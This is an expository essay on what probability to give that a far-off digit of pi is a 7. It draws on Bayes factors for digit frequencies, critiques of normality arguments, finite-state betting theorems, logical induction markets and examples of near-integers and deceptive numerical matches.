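Most mathematicians believe that the ten limiting frequencies are exactly equal. The flat prior gives this probability zero, since exact equality is a single point among infinitely many. Franklin (2020), in *Bayesian perspectives on mathematical practice*, points out that evidence can never raise a probability that starts at zero. A reasoner who takes exact equality seriously therefore has to give it a positive probability from the start.

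She can then calculate the Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the counts are if the digit frequencies are equal than if they are not. She multiplies her earlier odds that they are equal by this factor to get her new odds.

Gronau and Wagenmakers (2016) did this in *Bayesian Evidence Accumulation in Experimental Mathematics* for the first 100 million decimals of pi, e, the square root of 2 and log 2, counting only single digits. To calculate the probability of the counts under unequal frequencies, they had to specify which unequal frequencies were likely, and they tried several priors. One was flat. Another was equivalent to starting with the flat prior and then seeing each digit 49 times, which typically puts a digit's chance within about 0.013 of one tenth. The journal version adds a mixed prior, with half its weight on fairly similar frequencies and half on a single dominant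 digit.

| Constant | Flat prior | Concentrated prior | Mixed prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pi | 1.86 × 10³⁰ | 1.92 × 10²² | 1.41 × 10²⁷ |
| e | 2.61 × 10³⁰ | 2.69 × 10²² | 1.97 × 10²⁷ |
| Square root of 2 | 7.29 × 10³⁰ | 7.52 × 10²² | 5.52 × 10²⁷ |
| Log 2 | 7.58 × 10²⁹ | 7.81 × 10²¹ | 5.73 × 10²⁶ |

All twelve Bayes factors favour equal frequencies. For pi, someone who gave equal frequencies a one-in-a-million chance and compared that hypothesis with the flat prior would end up with odds of about 10²⁴ to 1 in its favour. For the first trillion decimals of pi, Gronau and Wagenmakers report a logarithm that corresponds to a Bayes factor of 3.9 × 10⁴⁶, though they print 3.65 × 10⁴⁶.

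### Why the factor grows so fast

Under the flat prior, every set of ten counts is equally probable. Nine of the counts can vary and the tenth makes up the total, so there are roughly n⁹/9! sets, each with a probability of about 9!/n⁹. If the frequencies are equal, each count is usually within a few multiples of √n of n/10. Nearly all the probability is then spread over roughly (√n)⁹ = n^4.5 sets, and a typical one has a probability of around 1/n^4.5. The Bayes factor for equal frequencies over the flat prior is the ratio of these two probabilities, so it grows like n^4.5.

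Stirling's approximation for factorials supplies the constant. The Bayes factor is about

0.00007 × n^4.5 × e^(−χ²/2),

where χ² is the chi-squared statistic of the counts. Ten times as many digits therefore multiply the factor by about 32,000 if χ² stays the same. The four factors in the flat-prior column correspond to chi-squared statistics of 7.3, 6.6, 4.5 and 9.1, which are all ordinary for a fair die. The factors are enormous mainly because 100 million is a large number of digits.

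The Bayes factor can also favour equality when an ordinary test rejects it, a disagreement statisticians call the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox. At some points between 82,100 and 254,000 digits, the counts for e were uneven enough to fail a chi-squared test at the 5 per cent level. With 100,000 digits and a statistic right at that threshold, the formula gives a factor of about 5 × 10¹⁴ in favour of equality. Counts that uneven are rare for a fair die, but a die with unknown loading is far less likely to produce those particular counts.

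### How much depends on the prior

The flat and concentrated priors give factors that differ about 97-million-fold. More digits will not change that ratio much, because after the first few thousand, new data multiply both factors by practically the same amount. The difference hardly matters when the factors are this large. But both priors give nearly all their weight to frequencies that a glance at the digits would rule out, so both factors compare equality with an alternative that is easy to beat.

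Suppose 7 had a chance of 0.1003 and the other nine digits shared the rest equally. In 100 million random digits, the count of 7s would typically be ten standard deviations too high, and any ordinary test would reject equality. The flat-prior Bayes factor would typically still favour exact equality, by roughly a hundred million to one. Gronau and Wagenmakers checked that their method can detect unequal chances. In 1,000 simulations of a million digits each, with one digit given a chance of 0.11, the Bayes factor always favoured inequality, by a factor averaging about 10²¹⁴. But that bias is more than thirty times as large as the one in this example.

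The factor for pi's first 100 million digits drops from 10³⁰ to about 4 if the alternative is a prior under which each digit's chance typically differs from one tenth by only 3 parts in 100,000. For still smaller departures it approaches 1, where the counts favor neither hypothesis. Gronau and Wagenmakers would object if this prior were chosen because the digits had turned out so even, since a prior should describe opinion before the data. But someone could hold that narrow prior from the start, and the counts would give her little reason to drop it.

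None of this matters much for a bet on one digit. The alternatives consistent with the counts all have digit frequencies very close to one tenth, so they all give a 7 a probability very close to one tenth.

### The Poisson argument for normality

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues tried to infer normality from the known digits in *An Empirical Approach to the Normality of π* (2012). They used the 15.9 trillion bits (about four trillion hexadecimal digits) that had passed their block-count tests. They modelled the 1s as a Poisson process, the standard model for events that arrive independently at a constant average rate. They argue that if pi is normal, the rate is one half per bit, and the distance from one 1 to the next exceeds d with probability e^(−d/2).

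They then looked for long gaps and found a run of 42 zeros between two 1s, but none of 43, 44 or 45. From this they calculated a probability of 4.3 × 10⁻³⁰⁶⁴, which they interpreted as the credibility of the claim that pi is not normal. The same calculation for the first 400 million bits had given 2.6 × 10⁻⁶⁶.

This reading gets the inference backwards. Bailey and colleagues calculated how probable the observed gaps would be if pi were normal, and a tiny probability would usually count against normality or against the model. To find the probability that pi is not normal, they would also have needed a prior and the probability of the same gaps if pi were not normal.

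The number is so small mostly because the Poisson model is a bad approximation for long gaps. For tosses of a fair coin, the chance of a gap longer than 42 is 2⁻⁴², but the Poisson model gives e⁻²¹, which is more than 3,000 times as large. This error compounds over trillions of gaps, so putting 2⁻⁴² into their formula changes the result from 10⁻³⁰⁶⁴ to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. That is still small mostly because it includes the chance of a long gap at one specified place. The gaps look ordinary. About eight trillion of the bits are 1s, so a fair coin would produce 0.9 runs of 43 or more zeros on average, and none about 40 per cent of the time.

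Even with the right formula, the model assumes what is in question, that 1s occur at one constant rate throughout the expansion and that each gap is independent of the ones before. If so, we can infer the rate everywhere, including around the googolth place, from the first 16 trillion bits. But the model rules out a number whose 1s become rarer further out before anyone looks at a digit. The abstract's claim that non-normality is extraordinarily unlikely does include the qualifier "in this model".

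### A bias that starts beyond the known digits

The Dirichlet calculation has the same weakness. Let N be any place beyond the 314 trillion known decimals. One hypothesis is that the digits of pi behave like fair throws of a ten-sided die at every place. Another is that they do so only up to place N, and every later digit is a 7 or an 8. Both hypotheses give the known digits the same probability, so the Bayes factor between them is 1, and seeing all 314 trillion digits should not change the odds a reasoner gives them.

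No known theorem rules out that every digit of pi after the googolth is a 7 or an 8. In 2007, the mathematician Timothy Gowers still called it "clearly ludicrous" to suppose this (quoted in Hoek 2021, *Chance and the Continuum Hypothesis*).

Computing more digits does little to rule out that the digits become uneven further on. Suppose a reasoner has 1 per cent credence that they become uneven by the googolth place, spread equally over the hundred orders of magnitude up to that place. The known digits cover about 14.5 of those orders. If they rule out a change in all 14.5, her credence falls only to about 0.86 per cent. By contrast, the same digits give factors above 10⁴⁶ against a die with unknown loading.

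### Reasons to doubt a late change

If the computed digits can't be evidence against a late change, any reason to doubt one has to come from the prior. One possible reason is that a late change is less simple, because describing it requires a place and an account of what happens after it, while "the digits are evenly distributed throughout" requires neither. This is a good argument against any particular place. In the example, each fifty-digit N gets a credence of only about 10⁻⁵⁴. But all the fifty-digit places together still get one in ten thousand, and a few remote places, such as the googolth, have very short descriptions. Simplicity alone therefore doesn't justify dismissing late changes as a group.

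The better reply is that nobody can think of anything that would cause such a change. In *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, Gowers (2023) argues that if pi is not normal, there must be a reason for the bias, and that almost any reason he can imagine would make the bias obvious within the first million digits. He admits that some mathematical patterns hold for a long time and then stop, but a bias in pi beyond the known digits would have to start late, and he finds it very hard to imagine a proof that it does. The known formulas for pi support his view. In the Bailey–Borwein–Plouffe series, for example, the same expression in k gives every term, and no part of it takes effect only from a particular k onward.

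Gowers relies on what he calls the no-coincidence principle, that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics always happens for a reason. In *Hard Proofs and Good Reasons*, DeDeo (2024) doubts that this is true in general. If a widely believed assumption in complexity theory holds, many true statements have no proof of reasonable length, and a proof of astronomical length is hardly a good reason. His possible counterexample involves a standard estimate for the number of primes up to x, which is too high for every x that anyone has checked. In 1914 J. E. Littlewood proved that the estimate switches between too high and too low infinitely often. The first switch happens at an extraordinarily large x, and DeDeo says that nobody has found a good reason why it happens there.

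The primes show that a long run of agreement can end very far out. But the theory of the primes explained why the estimate would eventually fail, and Littlewood could prove that it would without finding where. No such theory predicts a change in the digits of pi, so the example is a reason to keep some credence for a surprise but not to expect one.

Another objection is that the first digits are a biased sample. Hoek discusses the philosopher Alan Baker's version of it, and quotes Gottlob Frege's remark that position in the number series is not "a matter of indifference like position in space". Hoek grants that digits sampled evenly from the whole expansion would be better evidence, but says this doesn't make the existing evidence bad. Mathematicians often judge unproved conjectures correctly from similarly limited samples. The extracted hexadecimal digits around place 10¹⁷ widen the sample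 slightly, but there are only a few dozen of them, and they are still very near the start compared with a googol.

How firmly one can reject the idea that pi's digits are 7s and 8s from the googolth place onwards depends partly on what a prior is. Franklin defends the view that logic determines how strongly evidence supports a conclusion, so a person who expected those digits would be making a mistake. Subjective Bayesians require only that her probabilities obey the axioms, so they could call her odd but not irrational.

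### One digit, equal frequencies and full normality

A reasoner's credence in a late change affects her credence that pi is normal much more than her credence that a particular digit is a 7. Suppose she is certain that only two digits appear after some point before the googolth place, but has no idea which two. There are 45 possible pairs, and nine of them include 7. If all the pairs are equally likely, and each digit in a pair is equally likely at a given place, the probability of a 7 is 9/45 × 1/2, or one tenth. She should therefore still price the ticket at ten cents, even though she is sure that pi is not normal.

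Her probability changes only if she favours particular digits. If she gives credence t to the hypothesis that only 7s and 8s remain by the googolth place, and otherwise gives a 7 a probability of one tenth, her credence in a 7 is 0.1 + 0.4t. If t is one in a thousand, that is 0.1004.

Pi's ten digits could have equal limiting frequencies without pi being normal. The repeating decimal 0.0123456789 0123456789… from earlier isn't normal, but its digit counts are equal after every tenth digit. After 100 million digits, its flat-prior Bayes factor would be about 7 × 10³¹, higher than for any of the four constants Gronau and Wagenmakers tested.

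To support full normality, a reasoner would have to repeat the calculation for blocks of every length. Pairs of digits have 99 free frequencies, compared with nine for single digits, and triples have 999. Gronau and Wagenmakers see this as one of the main challenges for their approach, because even trillions of digits contain too few of the longer blocks. For those longer blocks, belief in normality relies on the argument that nothing would cause a bias.

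Every normal number has equal digit frequencies, so a coherent reasoner can't be more confident that pi is normal than that its digit frequencies are equal. She might give equal frequencies 99.9 per cent and normality 99 per cent. As with Champernowne's number, neither figure determines her probability for a 7 at a particular place.

A bet on whether pi is normal would also be harder to settle than a bet on one digit. It would take a proof that pi is normal or a proof that it isn't, and Gowers notes that normality may be unprovable.

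## The ten per cent rule in logical induction

In 1972 Claus-Peter Schnorr and Hermann Stimm proved that a sequence of digits is normal exactly when no gambler with a fixed amount of memory can grow rich by betting on its digits at fair odds. Logical induction, a theory from 2016, uses much more capable gamblers. It gives a precise sense in which one in ten is the right probability that a remote digit of pi is a 7, provided that such digits are as hard to predict as they seem.

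### A gambler with a fixed memory

A machine reads the decimal digits of a number one by one and can bet on each before reading it. It starts with $1. A ticket on any digit costs ten cents and pays $1 if that digit comes next, which is a fair price if all ten digits are equally likely.

The simplest machine has a single state, so it makes the same bet every time. Suppose it starts with $1 and always spends 1 per cent of its money on tickets for a 7. Each 7 then increases its money by 9 per cent, and every other digit reduces it by 1 per cent. Ten digits that include exactly one 7 multiply its money by 1.09 × 0.99⁹, or about 0.9957. After 10,000 digits with 1,000 7s, the machine has 1.4 cents left. If 1,100 of those digits had been 7s, it would have had about $210.

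A machine with more states can also exploit patterns in blocks of digits. The repeating decimal 0.0123456789 0123456789… contains every digit equally often, so no one-state machine can make money on it in the long run. But a two-state machine can remember whether the last digit was a 3. If it bets half its money on a 4 after each 3, and doesn't bet at other times, its money grows 5.5-fold every ten digits.

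The same idea works for every number that isn't normal, because some digit follows some block too often or too rarely. Bienvenu, Gimbert and Pulari (2025), in *The Agafonov and Schnorr-Stimm theorems for probabilistic automata*, describe a gambler that remembers just enough digits to recognise the block and bets only when it appears. The gambler's money exceeds an exponentially growing amount infinitely often, though the gambler may lose heavily in between if the frequencies keep fluctuating.

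On a normal number, every such gambler either eventually stops betting or loses money at an exponential rate. *Characterizing normality via automata and random matrix products* (2026) outlines why. The gambler keeps returning to certain states and spends a positive share of its time in each. By Agafonov's theorem, the digits it reads in each of these states are evenly spread, so any bet it makes there loses money as the 1 per cent bet did. The paper also proves that such a gambler gains nothing by making some of its moves at random, if we judge it by its expected winnings.

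*Asymptotic Divergences and Strong Dichotomy* (2019) calculates how fast the gambler loses money. It treats each bet as a division of all the gambler's money among the possible digits, so an equal division is the same as not betting. The 1 per cent bet, for example, puts 10.9 per cent on a 7 and 9.9 per cent on each of the other digits. The further the divisions are from equal, the faster the gambler loses money on a normal number.

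### A gambler who can compute pi

Nobody has proved that pi is normal, so nobody knows whether a machine of this kind could win by betting on pi's digits. A gambler with enough time and a growing memory could win by computing each digit in advance and betting everything on it, which would multiply its money by ten with every digit.

This gambler can compute the nth digit in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most a constant times some fixed power of n. Almarza and Figueira (2015) cite the result that if no polynomial-time gambler can succeed on a number's binary digits, the number is normal in every base. Pi, e and the square root of 2 all fail this stricter test, even if they are normal.

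A theory that gives a digit of pi a probability of one in ten therefore has to limit what the bettors can compute. Fixing their memory is too strict, because people and computers can do much more than bettors limited in this way. The alternative is to let the bettors compute for a reasonable time and ask them about digits too remote to compute in that time.

### A market in mathematical claims

In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) summarise their theory of logical induction, which they set out in full in 2016. They model a bounded reasoner as a market. Each day the market posts a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence in a formal language, and anyone can buy or sell tickets at that price. A ticket pays $1 if its sentence is true, so a price of ten cents represents a credence of one in ten.

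A separate program, the deductive process, keeps a growing list of proved sentences. For example, it might add every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters on day n. The reasoner must assign sensible probabilities to sentences that the list hasn't settled yet.

A trader is a rule that turns the price history, including the current day's prices, into orders to buy and sell. An efficient trader computes its rule for day n in time polynomial in n. Its orders must also vary continuously with the prices, because otherwise some sentences would have no workable price. For example, if a sentence is true exactly when its price is below 50 cents, a trader that bought below 50 cents and sold at 50 or above would profit at every price. A continuous trader that switches from buying to selling has to pass through a price at which it does neither.

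Logical induction values a trader's unsettled tickets in every plausible world. A plausible world is an assignment of "true" or "false" to all sentences that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the list so far. A trader exploits the market if its net worth, across all days and all the worlds plausible on each day, never falls below some fixed amount but has no upper limit. A logical inductor is a market that no efficient trader exploits.

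Suppose the market always prices "the thirteenth decimal of pi is a 7" at ten cents, and a trader buys one ticket every day. Until the sentence appears on the list, the trader could lose ten cents on every ticket bought so far. From then on, every ticket is worth $1 in all plausible worlds, and the trader gains 90 cents a day forever. The market can avoid exploitation only by eventually raising the price towards $1.

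Traders can also profit without knowing any digits, for example by buying all ten tickets on the googolth decimal when the full set costs less than $1. Such opportunities can't continue indefinitely in a logical inductor, so the prices in such sets eventually add up to about $1.

*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) compares this with a simpler market that pays only when somebody proves the sentence. Prices in that market would only be estimates of whether a sentence is provable. Valuing tickets in plausible worlds makes the prices of a sentence and its negation add up to $1 in the limit, even if neither has a proof.

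De Finetti's sure-loss argument rules out a ten-cent price whenever some gambler knows the digit. A logical inductor can lose to such a gambler, even many times, as long as no efficient trading rule can win an unlimited amount from it.

### The theorem on pseudorandom frequencies

Garrabrant and colleagues' theorem about digits applies to any infinite sequence of sentences, one for each day, that meets three conditions. A program must be able to write down the nth sentence in time polynomial in n. Each sentence must be provable or refutable. The sequence must also be pseudorandom with some frequency p, relative to a class of tests that the theorem specifies.

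Each test in this class is a weighting, which gives every sentence a weight from 0 to 1, with the weights adding up to infinity. A weighting of 0s and 1s selects an infinite subsequence. An efficient program must compute the nth weight, and it may use the market's prices up to day n, as long as the weight varies continuously with them. The sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p if, for every such weighting, the weighted share of true sentences approaches p. Agafonov's theorem uses the same idea with much weaker selectors.

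If all three conditions hold, the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches p as n grows.

For pi, Garrabrant and colleagues use the sentences "the decimal of pi at place Ack(n, n) is a 7". Ack is the Ackermann function, which is easy to define but grows very fast. In its usual version, the first three places are 3, 7 and 61, where pi has the digits 1, 6 and 5. The fourth place is 2^(2^(2^65536)) − 3. If these sentences are pseudorandom with frequency one tenth, the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches ten cents.

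The theorem assumes the frequency of one tenth rather than deriving it from the fact that there are ten digits. Even with the simplest weighting, which gives every sentence a weight of 1, the assumption requires that a tenth of these places hold a 7 in the long run, and nobody can show that infinitely many of them do.

Proving that pi is normal would not establish the assumption either. The doctored number, which has a 7 at every place that is a power of ten, is normal. But if the nth sentence were "the digit of this number at place 10ⁿ is 7", every sentence would be true and the price would approach $1.

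### Why the places are so remote

As n grows, the price a logical inductor gives on day n to "the nth digit of pi is a 7" approaches $1 when the claim is true and zero when it is false. This is because an efficient trader has time to compute the nth digit by then and would buy or sell accordingly. Summarising the result as "a logical inductor gives the claim about 10 per cent when n is large" is therefore wrong if it refers to the price on day n.

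Place 10ⁿ is a better choice, and makes the hundredth sentence about the googolth digit. Every known method needs at least about 10ⁿ steps to find the digit at place 10ⁿ, and that number soon exceeds any polynomial in n. But the weightings can also use the market's own prices, and the known algorithm for setting those prices takes much longer than polynomial time. If it ran long enough on day n to compute the digit at place 10ⁿ, the prices could reveal that digit. The sentences would then not be pseudorandom relative to this market.

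The Ackermann function avoids this by growing faster than any fixed stack of exponentials. For any reasonable version of the algorithm, the places soon lie too far out for either the traders or the market to compute their digits by the day in question. A faster way of extracting digits wouldn't necessarily help, because even writing out the place number in full would take too long.

A digit can be predictable even when it is very far along a decimal expansion. From n = 4 onwards, Ack(n, n) ends in a 3. In the repeating decimal 0.0123456789…, every place whose number ends in a 3 holds a 2, so an efficient trader could sell tickets on a 7 there with complete confidence. Nobody has found such a regularity in pi or proved that none exists. The conclusion about pi therefore depends on the assumption that its digits at these places are hard to predict.

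### How a trader would profit from the wrong price

Suppose the sentences are pseudorandom with frequency one tenth, but the price of the nth sentence on day n falls below eight cents infinitely often. A trader could then buy a whole ticket if the price is eight cents or less, a fraction of one if it is between eight and nine cents, and nothing if it is higher. Buying fractions keeps the trader's rule continuous.

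The trader must also limit its risk, so it never holds more than one unsettled ticket in total, counting fractions. If it bought a million tickets at nine cents before the list settled any of them, it would owe $90,000 in a world where they all lost. Checking whether the list has settled an old ticket might take too long, so on day n the trader runs each check for at most n steps and treats the ticket as unsettled until a check shows that it has been settled.

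Every sentence has a proof or a refutation, so the trader can always buy again eventually, and its total purchases grow without limit. The amounts it buys form one of the weightings in the theorem, since an efficient program computes them from the prices. The pseudorandomness assumption therefore implies that about a tenth of the tickets it buys win. A thousand tickets cost at most $90 and return about $100. The profit keeps growing while the risk stays limited, so the trader exploits the market. This is impossible if the market is a logical inductor.

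If the price rose above 12 cents infinitely often, a trader could sell tickets instead and pay out on about a tenth of them. The same argument works for any other gap, however small, so the price has to approach 10 cents.

A stronger version of the theorem covers some sequences in which the frequency never settles. Suppose the first sentence states that the digit of pi at place Ack(1, 1) is even, the next ten all state that the digit at place Ack(2, 2) is even, the next hundred do the same for Ack(3, 3), and so on. Each group, once complete, makes up about 90 per cent of the sentences so far, so the overall share of true ones could swing widely forever.

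The stronger version uses only weightings that limit the total weight placed on sentences before earlier ones have had time to settle. If the digits are hard to predict in this sense, the price still approaches 50 cents. A reasoner who uses that price as a probability may look badly calibrated after a long run of true sentences, but had no efficient way to do better.

### How to build a logical inductor

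Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by describing an algorithm that produces one. The algorithm lists all efficient traders by pairing every program with every polynomial time limit. It gives each trader every whole-dollar budget in turn and scales back its trades so that it can't lose more than that budget. It then combines all the trades into one large trader, with the trades of the kth trader on a budget of b dollars multiplied by 1/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ, so that all the traders together can lose at most $2.

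On day n, the algorithm searches for prices at which the merged trader can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars from that day's trades. Such prices exist because the trades vary continuously with the prices. Over all days, the merged trader can gain at most $1. If an efficient trader could exploit the market, the merged trader would receive a fixed fraction of its unlimited gains and would also gain without limit. This would contradict the $1 limit, so no efficient trader can exploit the market.

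The same calculation shows how long a wrong price may last. The hundredth trader on the list, with a budget of $1, has its trades scaled by 1/2¹⁰¹ in the merged trader. The merged trader can gain at most $1 and the others can lose at most $2, so the hundredth trader's own profit can't exceed 3 × 2¹⁰¹ dollars, or about $7.6 × 10³⁰. At a profit of one cent per ticket, it could buy about 7.6 × 10³² mispriced tickets before the proof guarantees a corrected price.

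### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem guarantees that the price will eventually stay within any chosen distance of ten cents, but it doesn't specify a time. The trader in the proof profits only when its tickets settle, and a ticket on the fourth Ackermann place or any later one settles only after a calculation that nobody could ever finish. Other traders might correct the price sooner, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will within any useful time.

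Traders can profit much more easily from wrong prices for digits that a computer will soon produce. If the digits behave like throws of a fair ten-sided die, a trader who buys 8,100 tickets on a 7 at nine cents each can expect a profit of $81, with a standard deviation of $27. The trader would very probably have made money when the computation finished.

For provable sentences in general, no computable rule can give a deadline for the price to reach, say, 99 cents, and likewise for every price closer to $1. Suppose there were such a rule. For any sentence, we could search for a proof and at the same time watch for a price that was still too low after its deadline. A logical inductor's price for an unprovable sentence stays below $1 in the limit, so it would eventually miss one of the deadlines. We could therefore always find out whether a sentence was provable, which Alan Turing's work on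 the halting problem shows no program can do. (Claims about single digits are easier, because a program can calculate the answer.)

The theorem also doesn't constrain the price of any one digit on any one day. A logical inductor is still a logical inductor if we change its prices on finitely many days, however we like. If the nth sentence is about the digit at place 10ⁿ, the hundredth is about the googolth digit, and the market could price "the googolth digit is a 7" at 55 cents on day 100 without violating the criterion. So someone who gives that claim a probability of 55% today doesn't break any rule of logical induction, although she would if she kept making the same mistake throughout the sequence.

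Once the deductive process proves what the googolth digit of pi is, the price of "it is a 7" must move towards $0 or $1. The theorem's 10 per cent applies to a new and more remote digit each day, rather than to one fixed digit forever.

Finally, the algorithm is far too slow for anyone to use. It has to account for every efficient trader, and it searches for suitable prices by brute force. It also can't direct its computation to a particular question that someone cares about. Savage had wanted a theory that took into account the time and effort that thinking takes, but logical induction doesn't determine whether a digit is worth computing.

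### Why its authors value it

Garrabrant and colleagues never meant the algorithm for practical use. They compare it to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s, which considers every computable hypothesis about a stream of data and gives simpler ones more weight. No computer can run Solomonoff's method exactly, but it provides an ideal to compare practical methods against. Logical induction is meant to do the same for uncertainty about mathematics and, unlike Solomonoff's method, is computable.

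The main attraction of logical induction is that many results follow from one requirement. Garrabrant and colleagues show that if no efficient trader can exploit a market, its prices will come to reflect many patterns before the deductive process proves the individual cases. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. For large enough n, a logical inductor will give a credence near 1 to "the nth output is 0, 1 or 2" by day n, even if running the program that far would take much longer. Its credences also obey the probability axioms in the limit. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* calls the theory the "crown jewel" of work on logical uncertainty.

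The theory explains how a credence of one in ten for a digit of pi can be reasonable although the digit is fixed and computable. A reasoner who keeps departing from the long-run frequency will lose to a simple rule, unless they have found a pattern that an efficient program could also use. This standard is more definite than Hacking's, which doesn't require anyone to learn from frequencies.

The theory grew out of earlier attempts to predict sequences of mathematical claims. The forum series *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* uses a test based on Benford's law, which says that the leading digit of many naturally occurring numbers is d with probability log₁₀(1 + 1/d). The task is to predict the first digits of Ackermann numbers, which grow far too fast for anyone to compute. A good method's credence that the first digit is a 1 should approach log₁₀ 2, or about 30.1 per cent. Treating the nine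 possible first digits as equally likely would give one ninth.

Some cases in that test are predictable. If n is a power of ten, the nth Ackermann number is too, so its first digit is 1. The series therefore has to assume that the sentences it uses are pseudorandom, just as the later theorem does for the digits of pi.

Logical induction can also work with less capable traders. If the traders have only linear time, meaning a number of steps proportional to n, the market is easier to run but learns fewer patterns. Garrabrant and colleagues suggested testing whether a market with a limited subject, a small collection of fast traders and approximate prices would learn to follow logical patterns in practice. They left that experiment to others.

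## When to depart from one in ten, and how to bet and keep score

In a logical inductor, ten cents remains the right price for a ticket on 7 only while no efficient trader can find a pattern in the digits. Someone pricing a real ticket also has to consider whether theory already determines the digit, whether the person who proposed the position looked at the digit first, and whether the seller has computed it.

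### Digits that theory gives away

If asked on the spot whether the 17th decimal of e^(π√163) is a 7, someone might reasonably say one in ten. But a single division would have shown that it is a 7. The number begins 262,537,412,640,768,743.99999999999925007, with twelve 9s after the point.

The explanation in Tom Rocks Maths' *why 163 is a really cool number but 262537412680768000 is even cooler* (2023) uses the j-function, which has the series

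j = 1/q + 744 + 196,884q + 21,493,760q² + ….

Write E for e^(π√163). If q is −1/E, the value of j is exactly −640,320³. It is a whole number because the number system built from √−163 has unique factorization into primes, as the ordinary whole numbers do, and 163 is the largest number for which this happens. Rearranging the series then gives

E = 640,320³ + 744 − 196,884/E + 21,493,760/E² − ….

The first two terms add up to a whole number. The third is about 7.5 × 10⁻¹³, which puts E just below that whole number and produces the twelve 9s. The fourth is about 3 × 10⁻²⁸, so dividing 196,884 by the whole number is enough to find the first 27 decimals.

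The formula also works for three smaller numbers with the same factorization property. The gaps in the third column below come from *Ramanujan's constant*, a page on Rosetta Code, a site that collects computer programs.

| d | Nearby whole number | Whole number minus e^(π√d) | 196,884 divided by the whole number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 885,480 | 0.22232 | 0.22235 |
| 43 | 884,736,744 | 0.00022253 | 0.00022253 |
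| 67 | 147,197,952,744 | 0.0000013375 | 0.0000013375 |
| 163 | 262,537,412,640,768,744 | 7.4993 × 10⁻¹³ | 7.4993 × 10⁻¹³ |

According to *Decimal expansion of exp(Pi\*sqrt(163))*, an entry in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), Charles Hermite discovered in 1859 that this number is very close to a whole number. In 1975 Martin Gardner claimed in *Scientific American*, as an April Fools' joke, that it was exactly whole.

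A reader who checked the joke on a computer could have gone badly wrong. Suppose she gave it a one-in-a-million chance of being true, then found that E lies within 10⁻¹² of a whole number. A random number does that with probability 2 × 10⁻¹², so the odds now seem to be 500,000 to 1 that E is whole. She has left out a third possibility, that some theory brings E very close to a whole number without reaching it. (Aleksandr Gelfond had already ruled out a whole number in 1934, with a theorem that makes E transcendental.)

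The series doesn't help with the googolth decimal of E. Its later terms contain E itself, and finding them to a googol places is as long a calculation as any other, so one in ten is still reasonable for that digit.

Solving the near-equality for pi gives log(640,320³ + 744)/√163, which matches pi to 30 decimals. *Very accurate pi approximation* (Cook, 2025) discusses a simpler version, 3 log(640,320)/√163, which matches pi to 15 decimals.

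### Matches that end

*Strange Series and High Precision Fraud* (Borwein and Borwein, 1992) gives a formula that agrees with pi for much longer. If you add up e^(−n²/10¹⁰) over all integers n, divide by 10⁵ and square the result, you get a number P that matches pi for more than 42 billion decimal places and then differs.

Calkin and Gallagher explain why in *No π for you!* (2024). Before squaring, the formula gives the total area of thin rectangles, each 1/10⁵ wide, under the curve e^(−x²). The exact area under the curve is √π, so P should be close to pi. A known identity for such sums shows that P exceeds pi by about 4π × e^(−π² × 10¹⁰), or 3.07 × 10^(−42,863,147,299). *Dubious Identities* (2023) also describes the unsquared sum as an excellent approximation to √π, not an identity.

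Someone who has compared the first billion decimals of P and pi and found no difference might be almost certain that they also agree at place 50 billion. Once she understands the identity, she should give a match there a probability of only about one in ten, until she works out the digits. For a place before the two numbers diverge, such as the ten-billionth, she can look up the decimal of pi and be practically certain that P has the same one.

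The 10¹⁰ in the formula determines where the match ends. Replacing it with 10²⁰ (and the 10⁵ with 10¹⁰) extends the agreement to about 4.3 × 10²⁰ digits, more than a million times as many as anyone has computed. With 10¹⁰⁰ it would extend past the googolth decimal. The resulting number isn't pi, but a reasoner should assign practically the same credences to its googolth digit as to pi's. The usual series for pi contain no large number that would single out a decimal place in this way.

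Some matches fail much sooner. The integral of (sin x)/x from zero to infinity is π/2. It remains π/2 if we multiply the integrand by sin(x/3)/(x/3), then by sin(x/5)/(x/5), and so on up to sin(x/13)/(x/13). Including the factor for 15 makes the integral about 2.3 × 10⁻¹¹ smaller than π/2, so its eleventh decimal is 7 instead of 9. Jonathan Borwein first took this for a software bug. Calkin and Gallagher trace the change in value to the sum 1/3 + 1/5 + … + 1/15, which is the first in the sequence to exceed 1.

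Theory can also pick out isolated wrong digits. The sum 4 − 4/3 + 4/5 − … approaches pi, and after 500,000 terms it begins 3.14159065358979324046. The sixth decimal is wrong, the next ten are right, and the 17th and 18th are wrong. The errors follow a series that begins −2/10⁶ + 2/10¹⁸ − 10/10³⁰, so anyone with a table of pi can correct the sum. After nine corrections, the corrections start to overlap and the pattern is no longer easy to see.

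### Positions chosen for their digits

The decimals of pi from place 762 to place 767 are all 9s. In random digits, the chance that some digit appears six times in a row that early is about 0.7 per cent, and the chance for 9s in particular is a tenth of that.

Most people who mention place 762 do so because of the famous run of 9s there. Suppose a friend asks for the probability that decimal 764 is a 7, and the reasoner has no time to look it up. If she thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that he chose a place inside the run, and that otherwise he chose blindly, she should give a 9 a probability of 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 82 per cent, and a 7 only 2 per cent.

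The way someone describes a position can also change the probability for a digit that nobody has computed. Suppose the digits of pi behave like throws of a fair ten-sided die, and someone asks about the digit just before the first six 9s in a row after the known decimals. That digit is almost certainly not a 9, because otherwise six 9s would have begun one place earlier. (The exception is a run that begins at the first new decimal.) The other nine digits are equally likely, so the probability of a 7 is one in nine.

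The digit just after the six 9s still has a one in ten probability of being a 7, because the description doesn't rule out another 9. But if the description is "exactly six 9s", the next digit can't be a 9, and the probability of a 7 rises to one in nine.

### When a stranger offers a bet

A stranger offers an eight-cent ticket that pays $1 if a certain digit of pi is a 7. If the probability of a 7 is one in ten, the ticket is worth ten cents. But a seller who has computed the digit would offer the ticket only if the digit was not a 7.

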